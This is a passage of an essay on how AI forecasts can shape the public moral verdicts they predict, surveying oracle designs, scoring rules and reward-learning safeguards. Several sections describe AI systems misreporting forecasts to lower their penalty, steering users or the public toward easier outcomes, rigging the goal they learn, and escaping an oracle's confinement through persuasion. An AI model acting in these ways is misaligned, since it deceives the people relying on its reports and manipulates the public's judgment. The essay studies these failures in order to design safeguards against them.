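The same thing can happen without anyone breaking that rule, if two companies each run a counterfactual oracle and make their random draws separately. When one company erases its answer, the public can usually still read the other's. Suppose each company erases one answer in 20, and the conforming public responds to whatever forecast it sees. Each oracle then learns from occasions on which, 19 times out of 20, the other one's forecast has moved people. If both give the same answer p, that answer settles where

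p = 0.95 × g(p) + 0.05 × 0.40

The solution is about 31 percent, close to the fixed point of 30 and far from the baseline of 40. With the majority-following public and the same baseline, the two oracles could settle near 12 percent or near 87 percent, depending on where they started, even though influencing the public is not a goal of either. A single draw that erased both answers at once would bring them back to 40 percent, but every forecaster the public listens to would have to agree to use the same draw.

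### Restricting the oracle to a short list of answers

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design is the *low-bandwidth oracle*. People do read its answers, but it has to choose them from a short list that its operators consider harmless. In the extreme case, it can only answer yes or no. The design is meant to stop an oracle from writing a message that persuades someone to release it, which is hard to do in a single word.

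A forecast that gives only the majority verdict, without a percentage, can still change that verdict. Suppose the oracle may say only "most people will accept the grief treatment" or "most people will reject it", and the conforming public reacts as if it had read 75 percent or 25 percent. If baseline acceptance is 40 percent, the first announcement raises it to 52.5 percent and the second lowers it to 27.5 percent, so either announcement comes true. For this public, the oracle can choose the outcome whenever the baseline is between 37.5 and 62.5 percent.

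Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend questions that are *top answer preserving*, meaning that the best answer is the same whether or not the oracle gives one. They say the worst questions are those where the oracle can make an unlikely outcome likely just by naming it. Whether people accept the grief treatment would be a suitable question if 10 percent accepted it before hearing a forecast, because no forecast could raise that to a majority. But a forecast is most useful when opinion is divided, which is also when it is most likely to change the majority view.

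The oracle's reward must also depend only on its next answer. Otherwise it could give a series of answers that are harmless individually but harmful together. Two oracles that each supply half of a long message could do the same if their operators can only check the halves together. With moral verdicts, the danger might be a series of small approvals, first for a sleeping pill for mourners, then for a medicine that dulls grief, then for one that removes it.

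They also suggest a way to grade recommendations that have no obvious right answer. To test whether an oracle picks good research projects, its operators could fund the project it recommends along with another drawn at random, and reward the oracle according to how much better its choice turns out. The same comparison could test an AI's inventions. If people get used to any new treatment to about the same degree, that effect would cancel out. But the public must not know which of the two the AI recommended.

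### Forecasting each possible action separately

A *conditional forecast* gives the expected outcome for each action someone might take. For example, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change forecasts temperatures under several scenarios for air pollution. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) identifies when making a forecast conditional stops it from influencing its own accuracy.

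Their example is an epidemic in which policymakers impose social distancing if the forecast chance of many cases is above one half. There will be few cases with distancing and many without it. A forecast above one half therefore leads to few cases, and a forecast of one half or less leads to many, so no single probability can be correct. The forecaster can instead state "many cases without distancing, few cases with it". Policymakers who read this will impose distancing, but the forecast would be correct whether or not they did.

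Boeken and colleagues call this property *forecast-invariance*. With Y for the outcome, A for the action and F for the forecast, the condition is

P(Y | A, do(F)) = P(Y | A)

do(F) means that someone makes the forecast F, whatever it is. In words, once we know which action people took, the forecast they received gives us no further information about the outcome.

The equation holds if the forecast affects the outcome only through the action and nothing else influences both. Boeken and colleagues prove that no other condition guarantees this in general. If we know only which things influence which, and the forecast can affect the outcome other than through the action, we can't be sure that any correct conditional forecast exists.

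Suppose a minister is deciding whether to open clinics for the grief treatment, and 60 percent of people will accept it if clinics open and 40 percent if they don't. The AI can report both figures to her in private, and they will be right whatever she decides. But if a newspaper prints them, some people will conform to the predicted majority. Acceptance would then be 65 percent with clinics and 35 percent without, so both forecasts would be wrong.

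The AI could add the published number to the list of conditions.

| | Nobody sees a forecast | The public reads "60 percent" | The public reads "70 percent" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinics open | 60% | 65% | 70% |
| No clinics | 40% | 45% | 50% |

Every entry is now correct, so the minister can see the effect of publication as well as the effect of clinics. The AI has essentially given her the response function. It cannot give the public the same table, because people would then respond to the table itself, and no column covers that case. Adding one would bring back the fixed-point problem, because its numbers would have to stay true after people read them.

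Forecasts can also be conditional on the description used. If an AI has to give a figure for each of the four descriptions in the earlier example, it can't present just one as the public's view, and the minister learns how much the figures depend on the wording.

### Misleading forecasts of actions that nobody takes

Conditional forecasts create a new incentive to misreport, because the forecaster is graded only on the action that people actually take. Boeken and colleagues adapt an example from the computer scientists Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm. For the grief treatment, suppose half of the public would accept it if hospitals offered it, and a quarter would if only private companies sold it. The minister chooses the option with the higher forecast and grades the AI by its squared error on one randomly chosen person.

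If the AI is honest, she chooses hospitals and its average penalty is 0.25. If it falsely claims that only 20 percent would accept hospital treatment, she chooses private sale and nobody discovers the lie. The AI's average penalty then falls to 0.19, because people are less evenly divided about private sale.

Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary scoring rules can't prevent this in general, even if the forecast affects the outcome only through the action. One of their two solutions is for the minister to pay the forecaster according to how well things turn out for her, plus a bonus for accuracy small enough that the forecaster never earns more from a worse action. For a moral verdict, she would have to say which outcome counts as good. If she rewarded the AI for high acceptance and it could sway the public directly, it would have an incentive to do so.

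The other way is to grade only part of the error. Boeken and colleagues show how to subtract the part that, as explained earlier, measures how divided people are. They estimate it from the verdicts of at least two people for each action. With *n* people, of whom a share *q* accept, the grade for a forecast *f* is

(*f* − *q*)² − *q*(1 − *q*)/(*n* − 1)

On average this equals the squared gap between forecast and outcome, so the AI no longer gains by making people unanimous. But its starting point could still determine which verdict the majority-following public reached, because forecasts of 10, 50 and 90 percent would all score equally well.

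Boeken and colleagues acknowledge that forecast-invariance may be hard to justify in practice. It is probably false for moral verdicts whenever the forecast is public, because people can conform to the forecast or react against it without any action by a minister.

### Setting forecasters against one another

*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) keeps conditional forecasts but has two or more AIs make them. Each AI's score is its own accuracy minus the average accuracy of the others, so the scores always sum to zero. If an AI persuades the minister to choose an action that is easier to forecast, the action is easier for its rivals to forecast too, so the difference in accuracy stays the same.

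In the hospital example with two AIs, the minister takes the more favorable forecast for each action and then chooses the action that looks best. Suppose one AI falsely forecasts that 20 percent would accept hospital treatment, and the other honestly forecasts 50. She chooses hospitals. The dishonest AI's average penalty is 0.34 and the honest one's is 0.25, so the dishonest AI loses by 0.09. If both had given the same false forecast, she would have chosen private sale and they would have tied. But either could have won by 0.09 by forecasting honestly about hospitals, so joint dishonesty is unstable. An AI that exaggerates an action's appeal also loses, because the minister may choose that action and discover the error.

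Hudson proves that in any equilibrium (where no AI can do better by changing its own forecasts), the minister ends up with the action she would have preferred if she had known the truth. He also proves that among scoring rules that don't favor particular outcomes, only zero-sum rules can achieve this. Developers are therefore unlikely to get this protection by accident.

He gives the example of an intensive care unit that provides extra care to patients whose forecast risk of death is above 70 percent. One type of patient has a 90 percent risk without extra care and a 20 percent risk with it. A single forecaster that optimizes its score will announce exactly 70 percent, so these patients receive no extra care and more of them die.

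Hudson tested zero-sum training on small neural networks in an invented environment with eight actions and eight outcomes. Networks trained with ordinary scores became better at predicting the outcome of whichever action the simulated user took but worse at predicting outcomes across all eight actions, because they steered the user towards actions with predictable outcomes. The user's benefit stopped improving. Under zero-sum training, both accuracy and benefit kept rising. Zero-sum training also undid steering that a network had already learned, and one version did so faster than removing the reward for steering.

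The proofs assume that all the AIs know the same truth, and Hudson leaves relaxing this assumption to later work. The actions must also be specific. Someone who asks for forecasts about restaurants but not dishes leaves room for an AI to influence the choice of dish. Similarly, "open clinics" leaves out the price, the age limit and the words on the leaflet. Hudson proposes searching in stages, halving the set of possible actions each time, so about ten comparisons are enough for a thousand versions of the policy.

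Competition between AIs doesn't stop a forecast from moving the public directly, and might even reward an AI for doing so. The proofs take each action's true chances of each outcome as given, but a published forecast can change those chances. Suppose one AI publishes a forecast of 90 percent acceptance, its rival publishes 50 percent, and the public, which follows the majority, believes the first. About 90 percent then accept, and the more persuasive AI wins. The minister would need to keep the forecasts private for the contest to test prediction rather than persuasion.

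### Objectives that give no credit for influence

The remedies so far apply to AIs that only make forecasts. An AI that also acts needs a different safeguard, because it can do things like open clinics or write leaflets. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes dividing the world into parts the AI may deliberately change and parts it may not, called *delicate*. A person's political beliefs are delicate because nobody can easily write down which beliefs an AI should promote, and an AI that set out to change them could do harm.

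The AI then receives credit only for effects that don't pass through the delicate part. In the paper's example, a robot's goal is to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round earns 1 point and the short way earns 10, but a person is blocking the short path, which runs beside a river. An ordinary robot pushes the person into the river and takes the short way. Farquhar and colleagues instead calculate the robot's reward as if the person were still blocking the path, so pushing gains nothing and the robot goes the long way. If the person falls in for some other reason, the robot takes the short way, since it may respond to changes it had no reason to cause.

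For the grief treatment, the delicate part is public opinion. Suppose an AI earns one point for each of 100 mourners who takes the medicine, and a mourner takes it only if they accept it. With clinics alone, 40 percent would accept it and the AI would earn 40 points. A publicity campaign that subtracts 5 points but raises acceptance to 70 percent would bring the total to 65. With a path-specific objective, the AI calculates its reward with acceptance held at 40 percent, so the campaign would reduce the total to 35 and the AI doesn't run it.

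Someone has to decide what value to hold opinion at, and Farquhar and colleagues give three ways to do it. Developers can simulate how opinion would have developed if the AI had followed some trusted default behavior, use a rule for how opinion usually changes, or freeze opinion where it started. Farquhar and colleagues consider the simulation the most principled choice.

The paper tests all three on a simulated website that recommends articles, taken from Krueger and colleagues' study of hidden incentives, in which users grow more interested in whatever they see. All three methods slowed the change in users' tastes without much loss of accuracy, but none stopped it. Even a recommender that chose articles at random caused some change. Krueger and colleagues' remedy, which keeps moving recommenders to new groups of users, slowed the change at first but led to more of it later, because it made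 the recommendations more accurate. An accurate recommender repeatedly shows people the same topics, and in this simulation that alone was enough to change their tastes.

The method is therefore safe only if any influence the AI has without a motive is harmless, a condition Farquhar and colleagues call *stability*. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable because people already withstand pressure from many directions. Opinions about a treatment that nobody had heard of last year are probably much less stable. Researchers use *impact incentive* for the broader case in which an AI's best course of action predictably changes something, whether or not the AI gains from the change.

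Experiments can't in general measure these path-specific effects over more than one step, so developers need a simulation or further assumptions. They also have to decide what counts as delicate, which Farquhar and colleagues call a complicated ethical decision.

### Learning a goal without choosing it

An AI may also have to learn its goal from people. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies what happens when an AI pursues its goal while still learning it. In the paper's example, a child asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts the answer as a goal. Success as a banker is worth 10 points and success as a doctor is worth 1.

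A child who knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father will say "doctor" can pick the easier goal by asking the mother. Armstrong and colleagues call this kind of learning process *riggable*, because the learner's actions change which goal it expects to end up with. An AI that knows how people respond to each description of the grief treatment is in the same position when it chooses which description to put in the poll.

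A process is *unriggable* if the learner's actions make no difference to the goal it learns on average. Suppose each parent is equally likely to name either career, independently of the other. Then each career is equally likely whichever parent the child asks. But when the parents disagree, the child still determines the answer by choosing whom to ask. Armstrong and colleagues show with a game of chess that this can matter. A coin decides which color an AI will play, and its goal is for that color to win. Before the toss, the AI can arrange to want the other color to win instead. Each color is still equally likely to be the one it wants to win, so the process is unriggable. But the AI now wants its own side to lose, which is much easier to achieve.

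The strictest standard is that the goal be *uninfluenceable*, meaning that it depends only on facts about the world that the AI cannot change. The AI's actions can then only help it discover those facts. The child's goal would meet this standard if the parents always agreed.

Armstrong and colleagues also trained simple programs to act out the example on a small grid. When a program knew that both parents would say "doctor", it avoided asking them. As long as it hadn't asked, it gave equal weight to both careers, so it went straight for the banker's money. An AI that expected the public to reject the grief treatment might put off consulting people for the same reason.

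One method uses a counterfactual to make any learning process uninfluenceable, so that the AI can't affect the goal it learns. Suppose an AI is told to pursue whatever goal is written in an envelope. If someone wrote the goal an hour ago, the AI can't affect it. If the goal is whatever the envelope will contain in an hour, the AI can write it itself. But the AI can't affect what someone would have written in an hour if nobody had switched it on. Farquhar and colleagues later showed that this method is a special case of their own, with the AI's goal as the "delicate" part, meaning the part the AI should have no incentive to manipulate. The counterfactual oracle is also closely related.

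The drawback is that much has to be settled in advance. According to Armstrong and colleagues, a learning process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. People will want to correct an AI when experience changes their minds about the grief treatment, but an AI that accepts corrections can also have an incentive to influence them. Carroll and colleagues' later comparison, described above, also found drawbacks in all eight objectives.

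### Influence without an incentive

The remedies differ in which of the three routes they cover.

| Remedy | Publishing the forecast | Acting on the forecast | Describing the option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed forecast | Blocked until someone opens it | Open, and the action reveals the forecast | Open |
| Counterfactual oracle | No reward for influence, but readers still react | No reward if the AI only answers questions | Open if the AI writes the description |
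| Low-bandwidth oracle | One word can decide a close verdict | Open | Limited, since the AI picks from a list |
| Conditional forecasts | Open unless the published number is a condition | Covered for each action listed | Covered for each description listed |
| Joint scoring | Open, and may reward the most persuasive forecaster | No reward for steering the choice | No reward if descriptions count as actions |
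| Path-specific objective | No reward, but side effects remain | No reward, but side effects remain | No reward, but side effects remain |
| Uninfluenceable learning | AI can't change its goal this way | AI can't change its goal this way | AI can't change its goal this way |

Developers could combine several of these safeguards. For example, a counterfactual oracle could privately give a minister conditional forecasts for each policy and each description, and someone else could write the leaflet. This would remove most of the reward for steering and keep the forecasts out of the news. But the minister would still act on what she read, and her clinics would still change how people judge the treatment.

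The path-specific objective, the counterfactual oracle and uninfluenceable learning all rely on what would have happened without the AI's influence. That works for an election, since voters would have chosen someone anyway. It fails for the grief treatment, because without the AI that invented it, there would be no treatment for people to judge. Freezing public opinion where it started doesn't help either, since nobody had an opinion about the treatment then.

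Developers therefore have to choose a comparison case in which the AI is only partly absent. They might use the verdict people would reach if the AI released the formula and then did nothing more, or if a human doctor had announced the same discovery. In either case, someone has to describe the medicine and decide who can get it. Suppose the developers assume that people read "removes a person's grief and leaves their memories intact", and 46 percent accept. The AI then has no incentive to push acceptance above 46 percent, and it withholds the treatment because there is no majority. If the developers had assumed "relieves the pain of bereavement", 55 percent would have accepted, and the same AI would have opened the clinics, with no greater incentive to influence anyone.

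## Can a forecast be neutral, and which verdict should count if it cannot?

"Neutral" can mean several things when applied to a forecast, and at least five of them matter for moral verdicts. One person could call an AI neutral because it has no incentive to sway anyone, another could deny it because the AI's choices still affect the verdict, and both could have a point.

- *Without effect*: people reach the verdict they would have reached if there had been no forecast.
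- *True once known*: the forecast still matches the verdict after people have read it and reacted.
- *Even-handed*: if several forecasts would come true, the forecaster's way of choosing among them favors neither acceptance nor rejection.
- *Disinterested*: the forecaster gains nothing from one verdict rather than another.
- *Reason-giving*: the forecast changes people's minds only by giving them reasons that bear on the option itself.

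### Testing the five meanings

For the conforming public described earlier, a forecast of 50 percent leaves acceptance at its baseline of 40 percent, so the forecast is wrong by 10 points. The only forecast that comes true is 30 percent, and it reduces support for the treatment by a quarter.

A forecast can have no effect on the verdict and still be accurate once people know it only if announcing the baseline verdict, b, leaves the verdict at b. If g(b) is the verdict after b is announced, this condition is g(b) = b. A public that conforms in this way meets it only if b is exactly 50 percent.

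In *Performative Power in Science*, the philosopher Philippe van Basshuysen uses the term *performative power* for a forecast's capacity to change what it predicts. It depends on how many people the forecast reaches, whether they believe it and how much it matters to them. He measures it by how far outcomes move from the baseline, which he admits is hard to estimate. Averaged over every forecast from 0 to 100 percent, the AI's forecast moves the conforming public by 12.5 points, and by half as much if people trust it half as much. Van Basshuysen also notes that forecasts that come true typically differ from the baseline, so anyone who wants accurate public forecasts has to accept some steering.

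Even a forecast of 50 percent may change people's verdicts. If it persuades 3 percent of them to start accepting the treatment and another 3 percent to stop, 6 percent have changed their verdicts, but the share who accept it is still 40 percent.

Even-handedness is only an issue when more than one forecast would come true, as with the majority-following public, where forecasts of about 10, 50 and 90 percent all would. Suppose the baseline is again 40 percent. The AI could toss a coin between 10 and 90, publish 50 because it is nearest to the baseline, or publish 10 because it keeps the same side in the majority. Each rule would give the mirror-image answer if the words "accept" and "reject" were swapped, so none of them favors a side. Yet they lead to different results, and the coin toss could turn a minority of 40 percent into a majority of 90 percent.

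A disinterested forecaster can also have a large effect. The counterfactual oracle, for example, gains nothing from either verdict, but people still react when they read its forecast. The people who publish the forecast may have a stake even if the forecaster doesn't. If a drug company asks a disinterested AI for a forecast in each of 20 towns and releases only the forecasts above 50 percent, the public gets a biased picture even though the AI made every forecast honestly.

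The forecast "70 percent will accept it" gives readers a reason to accept the treatment if they take it as evidence about the treatment, but not if they just want to agree with the majority. A poll would show the same change in opinion either way. The AI could leave out the number and publish what it expects people to learn, such as that patients still visit the graves of those they have lost. Readers could check and dispute that claim, but the AI would still decide which expectations to mention.

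The table gives the results for the conforming public, whose reaction is pure conformity, so none of the forecasts is reason-giving.

| What the AI publishes | Acceptance afterwards | Without effect? | True once known? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40% | Yes | There is no public forecast |
| 30 percent | 30% | No | Yes |
| 40 percent | 35% | No | No |
| 50 percent | 40% | On the total | No |

An AI can be even-handed and disinterested in every case, since those words describe how it chooses a forecast. If people responded only to evidence, a published forecast could also be true once known and give people reasons. It would then be neutral in all four ways, but it would usually still change the verdict, because good reasons change minds. Someone who thinks moral judgment should respond to reasons will not object to that change, and will find it strange to want a forecast with no effect from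 an AI that knows something relevant.

### Is silence neutral?

People form an idea of what others think whether or not an AI tells them, so withholding a forecast does not ensure an uninfluenced verdict. Suppose the conforming public has heard mainly from the treatment's loudest opponents and believes that only 10 percent accept it. These people will behave as if they had read a forecast of 10 percent, and 20 percent of them will accept. This is their baseline verdict, because they reached it without a forecast, but it depends on a mistake about public opinion. Publishing a forecast of 30 percent would raise acceptance to 30 percent, while publishing nothing would leave the mistake uncorrected.

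Jakob Ortmann's *Performative Paternalism* (2025) discusses an economist who expects a bank run. Announcing the forecast would make a run more likely, but keeping quiet to prevent one would mean managing depositors' behavior by deciding what they may know. Ortmann argues that when a scientist cannot avoid choosing for other people, at least one of the options must be justifiable.

A forecast can intrude more than silence does. Without the AI, people's impressions of public opinion come from neighbors, newspapers and campaigners with conflicting aims, whose influences partly offset one another. A forecast from a trusted AI pushes all its readers the same way. An AI that stays silent can also give a forecast later, but it can't make people forget one it has already given. These are good reasons to favor silence by default on questions that people were already discussing. They are weaker for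 the grief treatment, because almost everything people know about it comes from the AI or from whoever sells it.

Withholding a forecast can also reveal it if the AI decides whether to publish after seeing the result. If it publishes whenever it expects a majority to accept, people will learn that no announcement means it expects a majority to reject. Someone has to set the publishing rule before anyone knows the forecast. Election law offers an imperfect model of such a rule. Italy forbids publishing opinion polls in the last fifteen days before a vote, but parties can still commission polls and keep the results to themselves, so insiders are better informed than voters.

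### The argument over pandemic models

Philosophers of science have argued about a forecast that may have changed what it predicted, though it concerned illness rather than moral opinion. In March 2020 a team at Imperial College London published projections of the Covid-19 epidemic, including a graph comparing the expected demand for intensive-care beds with the number available. In *Three Ways in Which Pandemic Models May Perform a Pandemic*, van Basshuysen, White and colleagues (2021) describe how the projections may have altered the epidemic.

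The Imperial projections may have changed the advice scientists gave. The British government's advisory group had been listing measures for ministers to choose from, but two days after it first discussed the Imperial paper, it made one firm recommendation, to close schools. The projections also changed policy, since the government dropped its earlier strategy and within days adopted almost all the measures the Imperial team had recommended. The projections may have changed what individuals did too, though van Basshuysen and colleagues consider this more speculative. For example, under a rule that let a household meet one other person, someone could see a different friend every night or the same friend all year. How seriously people took the forecast could affect which they did.

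Van Basshuysen and colleagues compare the modelers to a doctor who tells a patient that he will probably die of a heart attack within ten years if he goes on smoking and drinking. If the warning makes the patient change his habits, nobody holds his survival against the doctor. The researchers conclude that people may count a model's good influence in its favor afterwards, but hold that scientists must not choose or build a model for its influence, a practice they call "wishful modelling".

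Eric Winsberg and Stephanie Harvard reject even that. According to Ortmann, they hold that influence is never a legitimate purpose for a model, because scientists who use one to bring about a result impose their own values while seeming only to report facts. Ortmann separates four complaints here. Against an AI that publishes "90 percent will accept" to make mourners feel better, the complaints would be that it presents a campaign as a forecast, does legislators' job, misrepresents where opinion is heading, and overrides people who think that the living owe grief to the dead.

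Ortmann also doubts that scientists can wait until afterwards to judge a forecast's influence. A doctor knows that her warning may change the patient's behavior and chooses her words accordingly. A modeler who expects people to react would have to pretend otherwise in order to leave influence aside until later. Modelers could instead include the reaction in the model, but when several forecasts would each come true if published, someone still has to choose one. The survey *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) reports that Donal Khosrowi, who worked on the pandemic paper, is dissatisfied both with treating influence as a merit, which may let values distort the models, and with trying only to counteract it, which may give up real benefits.

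A forecast's influence is harder to judge afterwards when it concerns moral verdicts than when it concerns an epidemic. People can compare an epidemic's death toll with what they wanted, and almost everyone wanted fewer deaths. But if a forecast has raised acceptance of the grief treatment from 40 to 70 percent, the public asked to judge its influence is one whose judgment it has already changed. Most people will say that it helped others see the truth.

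In his later paper, van Basshuysen turns to who holds the influence, which he thinks becomes a problem when it is out of proportion to a forecast's quality. His example is a 2010 paper by the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff, which linked public debt above 90 percent of national income to falling output. Governments cited it to justify spending cuts before a graduate student, Thomas Herndon, and his co-authors found a spreadsheet error and other flaws. Several similar studies had reinforced the result, and van Basshuysen warns that a group of scientists who all make the same mistake can dominate as thoroughly as a single influential scientist.

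This test is useful for the AI in the grief example, which has close to a monopoly because it invents the treatment, describes it and forecasts its reception. A second forecaster would help only if it were independent. If one AI forecast 20 percent acceptance and another 80, and the conforming public went by the average, acceptance would stay at 40 percent. But two AIs trained on the same data would probably publish similar numbers and make each other more credible.

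The test is harder to apply to the forecast's quality. Van Basshuysen suggests that, other things being equal, a forecast that matches the outcome it helped to produce is better than one that doesn't. By that standard, a 90 percent forecast is good if it makes itself true for the majority-following public, and the AI's power looks well earned. He acknowledges the objection that such a forecast may be right only because it influenced the outcome, and that a stricter standard may be necessary. For moral verdicts, that standard would at least have to take into account how many people changed their minds because of the number alone.

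### Who answers for a forecast?

King and Mertens, in *Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction*, explain why it is difficult to hold anyone responsible. They describe the *process mistake* of treating something as beyond the influence of one's own work when that work affects it. A developer who makes this mistake can say that the AI only predicted opinion on the grief treatment, and a health minister who relied on the prediction can say that she only prepared for what was coming. Neither intended to change anyone's verdict, and each regards the change as someone else's responsibility.

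*We Need to Talk About Self-Fulfilling Predictions* (Khosrowi, Ahlers and van Basshuysen, 2025) argues that developers, the organizations that use their systems, and regulators all acquire new responsibilities when predictions shape outcomes. It also argues that research on fairness in machine learning has concentrated on bias and discrimination and largely neglected this problem. Either problem can occur without the other. A forecast of the grief treatment's acceptance could be equally accurate for every religious and ethnic group and still have changed the judgments of all of them.

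The philosopher Carissa Véliz is more suspicious of forecasters' motives. In the podcast episode *Prophecy* (Véliz and Green, 2026), she discusses her book of the same name, which compares AI to the oracles and astrologers of earlier societies. She argues that public predictions are, more often than not, "power plays in disguise". A technology executive who announces that everyone will soon use AI for everything seems to be describing the world, but he wants listeners to buy his product and so make the prediction true.

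Véliz would stop people from predicting individuals' futures in matters such as jobs, grants and criminal sentences, because she thinks such predictions amount to passing sentence on the person. If many employers use similar algorithms, an applicant rated unemployable by one may be rated unemployable by all of them. The applicant then finds no work, and a company can claim that its prediction was accurate. She cites ancient Rome as a precedent for legal limits, since it banned predictions of a person's death because the person so often ended up murdered.

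She accepts predictions about populations, such as those in public health. A forecast of how many people will accept the grief treatment is about a population, but so is the executive's claim that everyone will use AI. Her question about who benefits is therefore more helpful here than her distinction between individuals and populations. If the company that makes the medicine also publishes the forecast, readers have a clear reason to doubt it. Her claim that most public predictions are bids for power is harder to assess, because she supports it in the conversation with examples, not a count.

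Véliz advises people to treat predictions as "invitations for defiance" and to ask whether they want the predicted future. Asking that question protects people, but automatic defiance does not. The contrary public described earlier moves away from whatever forecast it reads, so a company could raise acceptance of the treatment from 40 to 65 percent by announcing that nobody would accept it.

### "I'll be glad I did it"

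If every forecast affects the verdict, an AI instructed to follow people's judgment needs to know which judgment to follow. The verdict people reach before the grief treatment exists is the least influenced by the AI, but they are reacting only to a description. The verdict they reach after living with the treatment draws on experience, but it also reflects having got used to the treatment. The verdict they would reach by careful reflection without the AI is the most attractive in theory and close to what Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition aims at, but nobody can observe it.

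The usual argument for counting the later verdict is that people will be glad. In *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, the philosopher Elizabeth Harman (2009) starts with an ordinary example. She was deciding whether to work on a paper or go to a movie, realized that she would be glad the next day if she had worked, and concluded that she should work. An AI that opens grief clinics because 70 percent of people will later approve of them is reasoning in much the same way.

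Harman gives two cases where such reasoning fails. In one, a drug warps a person's perceptions so that she makes terrible choices and is happy with them. In the other, an explorer knows that an expedition will give her misleading evidence of a great discovery, so she will wrongly think it was worthwhile. In each case the person can predict that she will be glad, but she still has no reason to go ahead. Harman therefore limits the argument to gladness that is reasonable and doesn't come from misleading evidence.

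People who disagree about the grief treatment will also disagree about whether it passes this test. An opponent can say the treatment works like the warping drug, because patients who no longer grieve have lost the feeling that would let them recognize what they gave up. A supporter can say that grief distorted how patients saw their loss, and that they now see it more clearly. Both can accept the forecast that 70 percent of people will be glad, so it cannot settle their disagreement.

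The argument also fails in some cases where the gladness is reasonable. Harman imagines a fourteen-year-old girl who is considering having a child. If she has one now, she will love it and be glad she had it. If she waits until her twenties, she will love the child she has then and be glad she waited. The argument therefore supports both conceiving now and waiting, yet Harman thinks conceiving at fourteen would be unreasonable because the girl's life would go much better if she waited.

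Harman's explanation is that whom we love can affect what it is reasonable to prefer. After the birth, the mother can reasonably prefer the world in which her child exists, even if she agrees that waiting would have been better. She has no such child to love beforehand, so she cannot use her later preference as a reason not to wait.

Something similar could happen with the grief treatment. Suppose a widower takes the medicine, remarries within a year and has a daughter who would never have been born if he had grieved in the ordinary way. He is reasonably glad he took it, but he is glad because of her, and that is no evidence that removing grief is a good idea. If a poll asked whether people were glad the clinics had opened, he would be among the 70 percent.

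Harman's most contested example is about parents deciding whether their deaf baby should get a cochlear implant, a surgically fitted hearing device. If they refuse, they may come to love an adult whose character was shaped by deafness, and be glad they refused. Harman doesn't think it follows that they should refuse now. She also believes that being deaf is worse than being able to hear, which many deaf advocates reject, but her objection to this reasoning doesn't depend on that belief.

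She leaves open whether a stricter test would work, one that tells people to act if they would be glad to have acted and would regret not acting. This test avoids giving the girl contradictory advice, because the girl would be glad either way. But it is hard to apply to an option that the AI withholds, since people who have never heard of the grief treatment will not regret its absence. Somebody would have to tell them about it before they could compare the two futures, which brings back the problem of description.

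### When to trust a later judgment

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed a principle for beliefs in 1984 that resembles the argument from later gladness. According to his *reflection principle*, if you suppose that tomorrow you will be 80 percent confident of something, you should be 80 percent confident of it on that supposition now. In symbols, with P₀ for present confidence and P₁ for future confidence,

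P₀(A | P₁(A) = r) = r

The principle is attractive because your future self will usually know what you know and a little more. It fails when something other than learning will change the belief. As a counterexample, the philosopher David Christensen imagines a drug that makes people confident that they can fly. Someone about to take it should expect to become confident, but should not be confident now. Harman's version of the principle therefore requires that the person be in no worse a position to judge later than now.

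Harman argues that even if this principle holds for beliefs, the matching principle for preferences is false. Beliefs always aim at the truth, which doesn't change with the believer, but what it is reasonable to prefer does change, as the mother's case shows. Moral verdicts seem to fall between beliefs and preferences. If "the grief treatment is permissible" states a fact, then a better-informed later verdict deserves some deference, as an expert's would. If it expresses what people have come to care about, the later verdict may be reasonable for those people but have no authority over people now.

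Even on the first view, people should defer only to the part of the change that comes from learning. Suppose an AI forecasts that acceptance will rise from 40 to 70 percent, and researchers compare three similar towns.

| Town | What people have | Share who accept |
|---|---|---|
| Ashby | A description of the treatment | 40% |
| Burley | The same description, plus interviews with patients, their families and critics | 52% |
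| Corley | Clinics for five years | 70% |

The 12-point gap between Ashby and Burley shows what people can learn by listening to others. The other 18 points in Corley are harder to interpret. Some of the change may come from knowledge that an interview can't convey, and some from habituation or the kind of rationalization that Laurin studied. The interviews also frame the option, so someone with no stake in the result would have to choose them.

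Philosophers use the term *adaptive preferences* for wants that people have adjusted to what they can get, as in the sour-grapes effect described earlier. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) discusses them. The economist Amartya Sen has raised a related worry about measuring welfare by satisfaction, since very poor people may learn to want little and so appear content. The forecast for the grief treatment could hide this kind of adjustment. If employers cut bereavement leave from two weeks to two days because a medicine exists, a worker may come to approve of the medicine because she no longer has time to grieve.

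Elster treated reversibility as a clue to whether someone has learned something or merely adjusted, since a preference that comes from adjustment should fade when circumstances change back. Researchers could apply this test in Corley by closing the clinics for a year and seeing whether acceptance falls. But the result would be ambiguous, because people may also turn against a treatment once they can't have it. Closing clinics that mourners rely on would also be hard to defend.

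Critics of the idea of adaptive preferences object that it encourages outsiders to overrule people whose lives they don't understand. The worker may know that two days' leave is unfair and still judge, correctly, that the medicine is her best choice. The best answer to this objection is to offer her two weeks' leave and ask again. If she still approves of the medicine, nobody has grounds to discount her view. If she no longer wants it, her earlier approval was a judgment about her employer as much as about the treatment.

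Nora Ammann, an AI alignment researcher, distinguishes legitimate from illegitimate changes in values. On her account, legitimacy has to do with whether people keep the power to determine how their own values develop. This moves attention from the final verdict to how people reach it. A mourner who can ask how the AI chose its description, hear from patients who regret the treatment, and change her mind later has more of that power than one who finds the medicine on her hospital tray. Ammann also worries that AI could make values settle too early and so stop legitimate change. An AI that always went by people's first reactions would risk that.

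This power comes in degrees, and every upbringing shapes people in ways they never chose, so someone who counts only fully self-directed change as legitimate will find very little that qualifies. Comparing processes is easier, and Burley's gives people more control over their verdict than Corley's, even if neither is perfect.

On these arguments, the AI shouldn't let any single verdict decide everything. The earlier verdict is a reasonable guide to whether a small trial may begin, because the people who must live with the trial haven't yet adapted to it. A later verdict should count for more in deciding whether the treatment stays, if people could still end it and had real alternatives. What people would conclude by reflecting without the AI can't be measured directly, but groups like the one in Burley can give some indication of it without a forecast from the AI.

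### Can people use a forecast of their own verdict?

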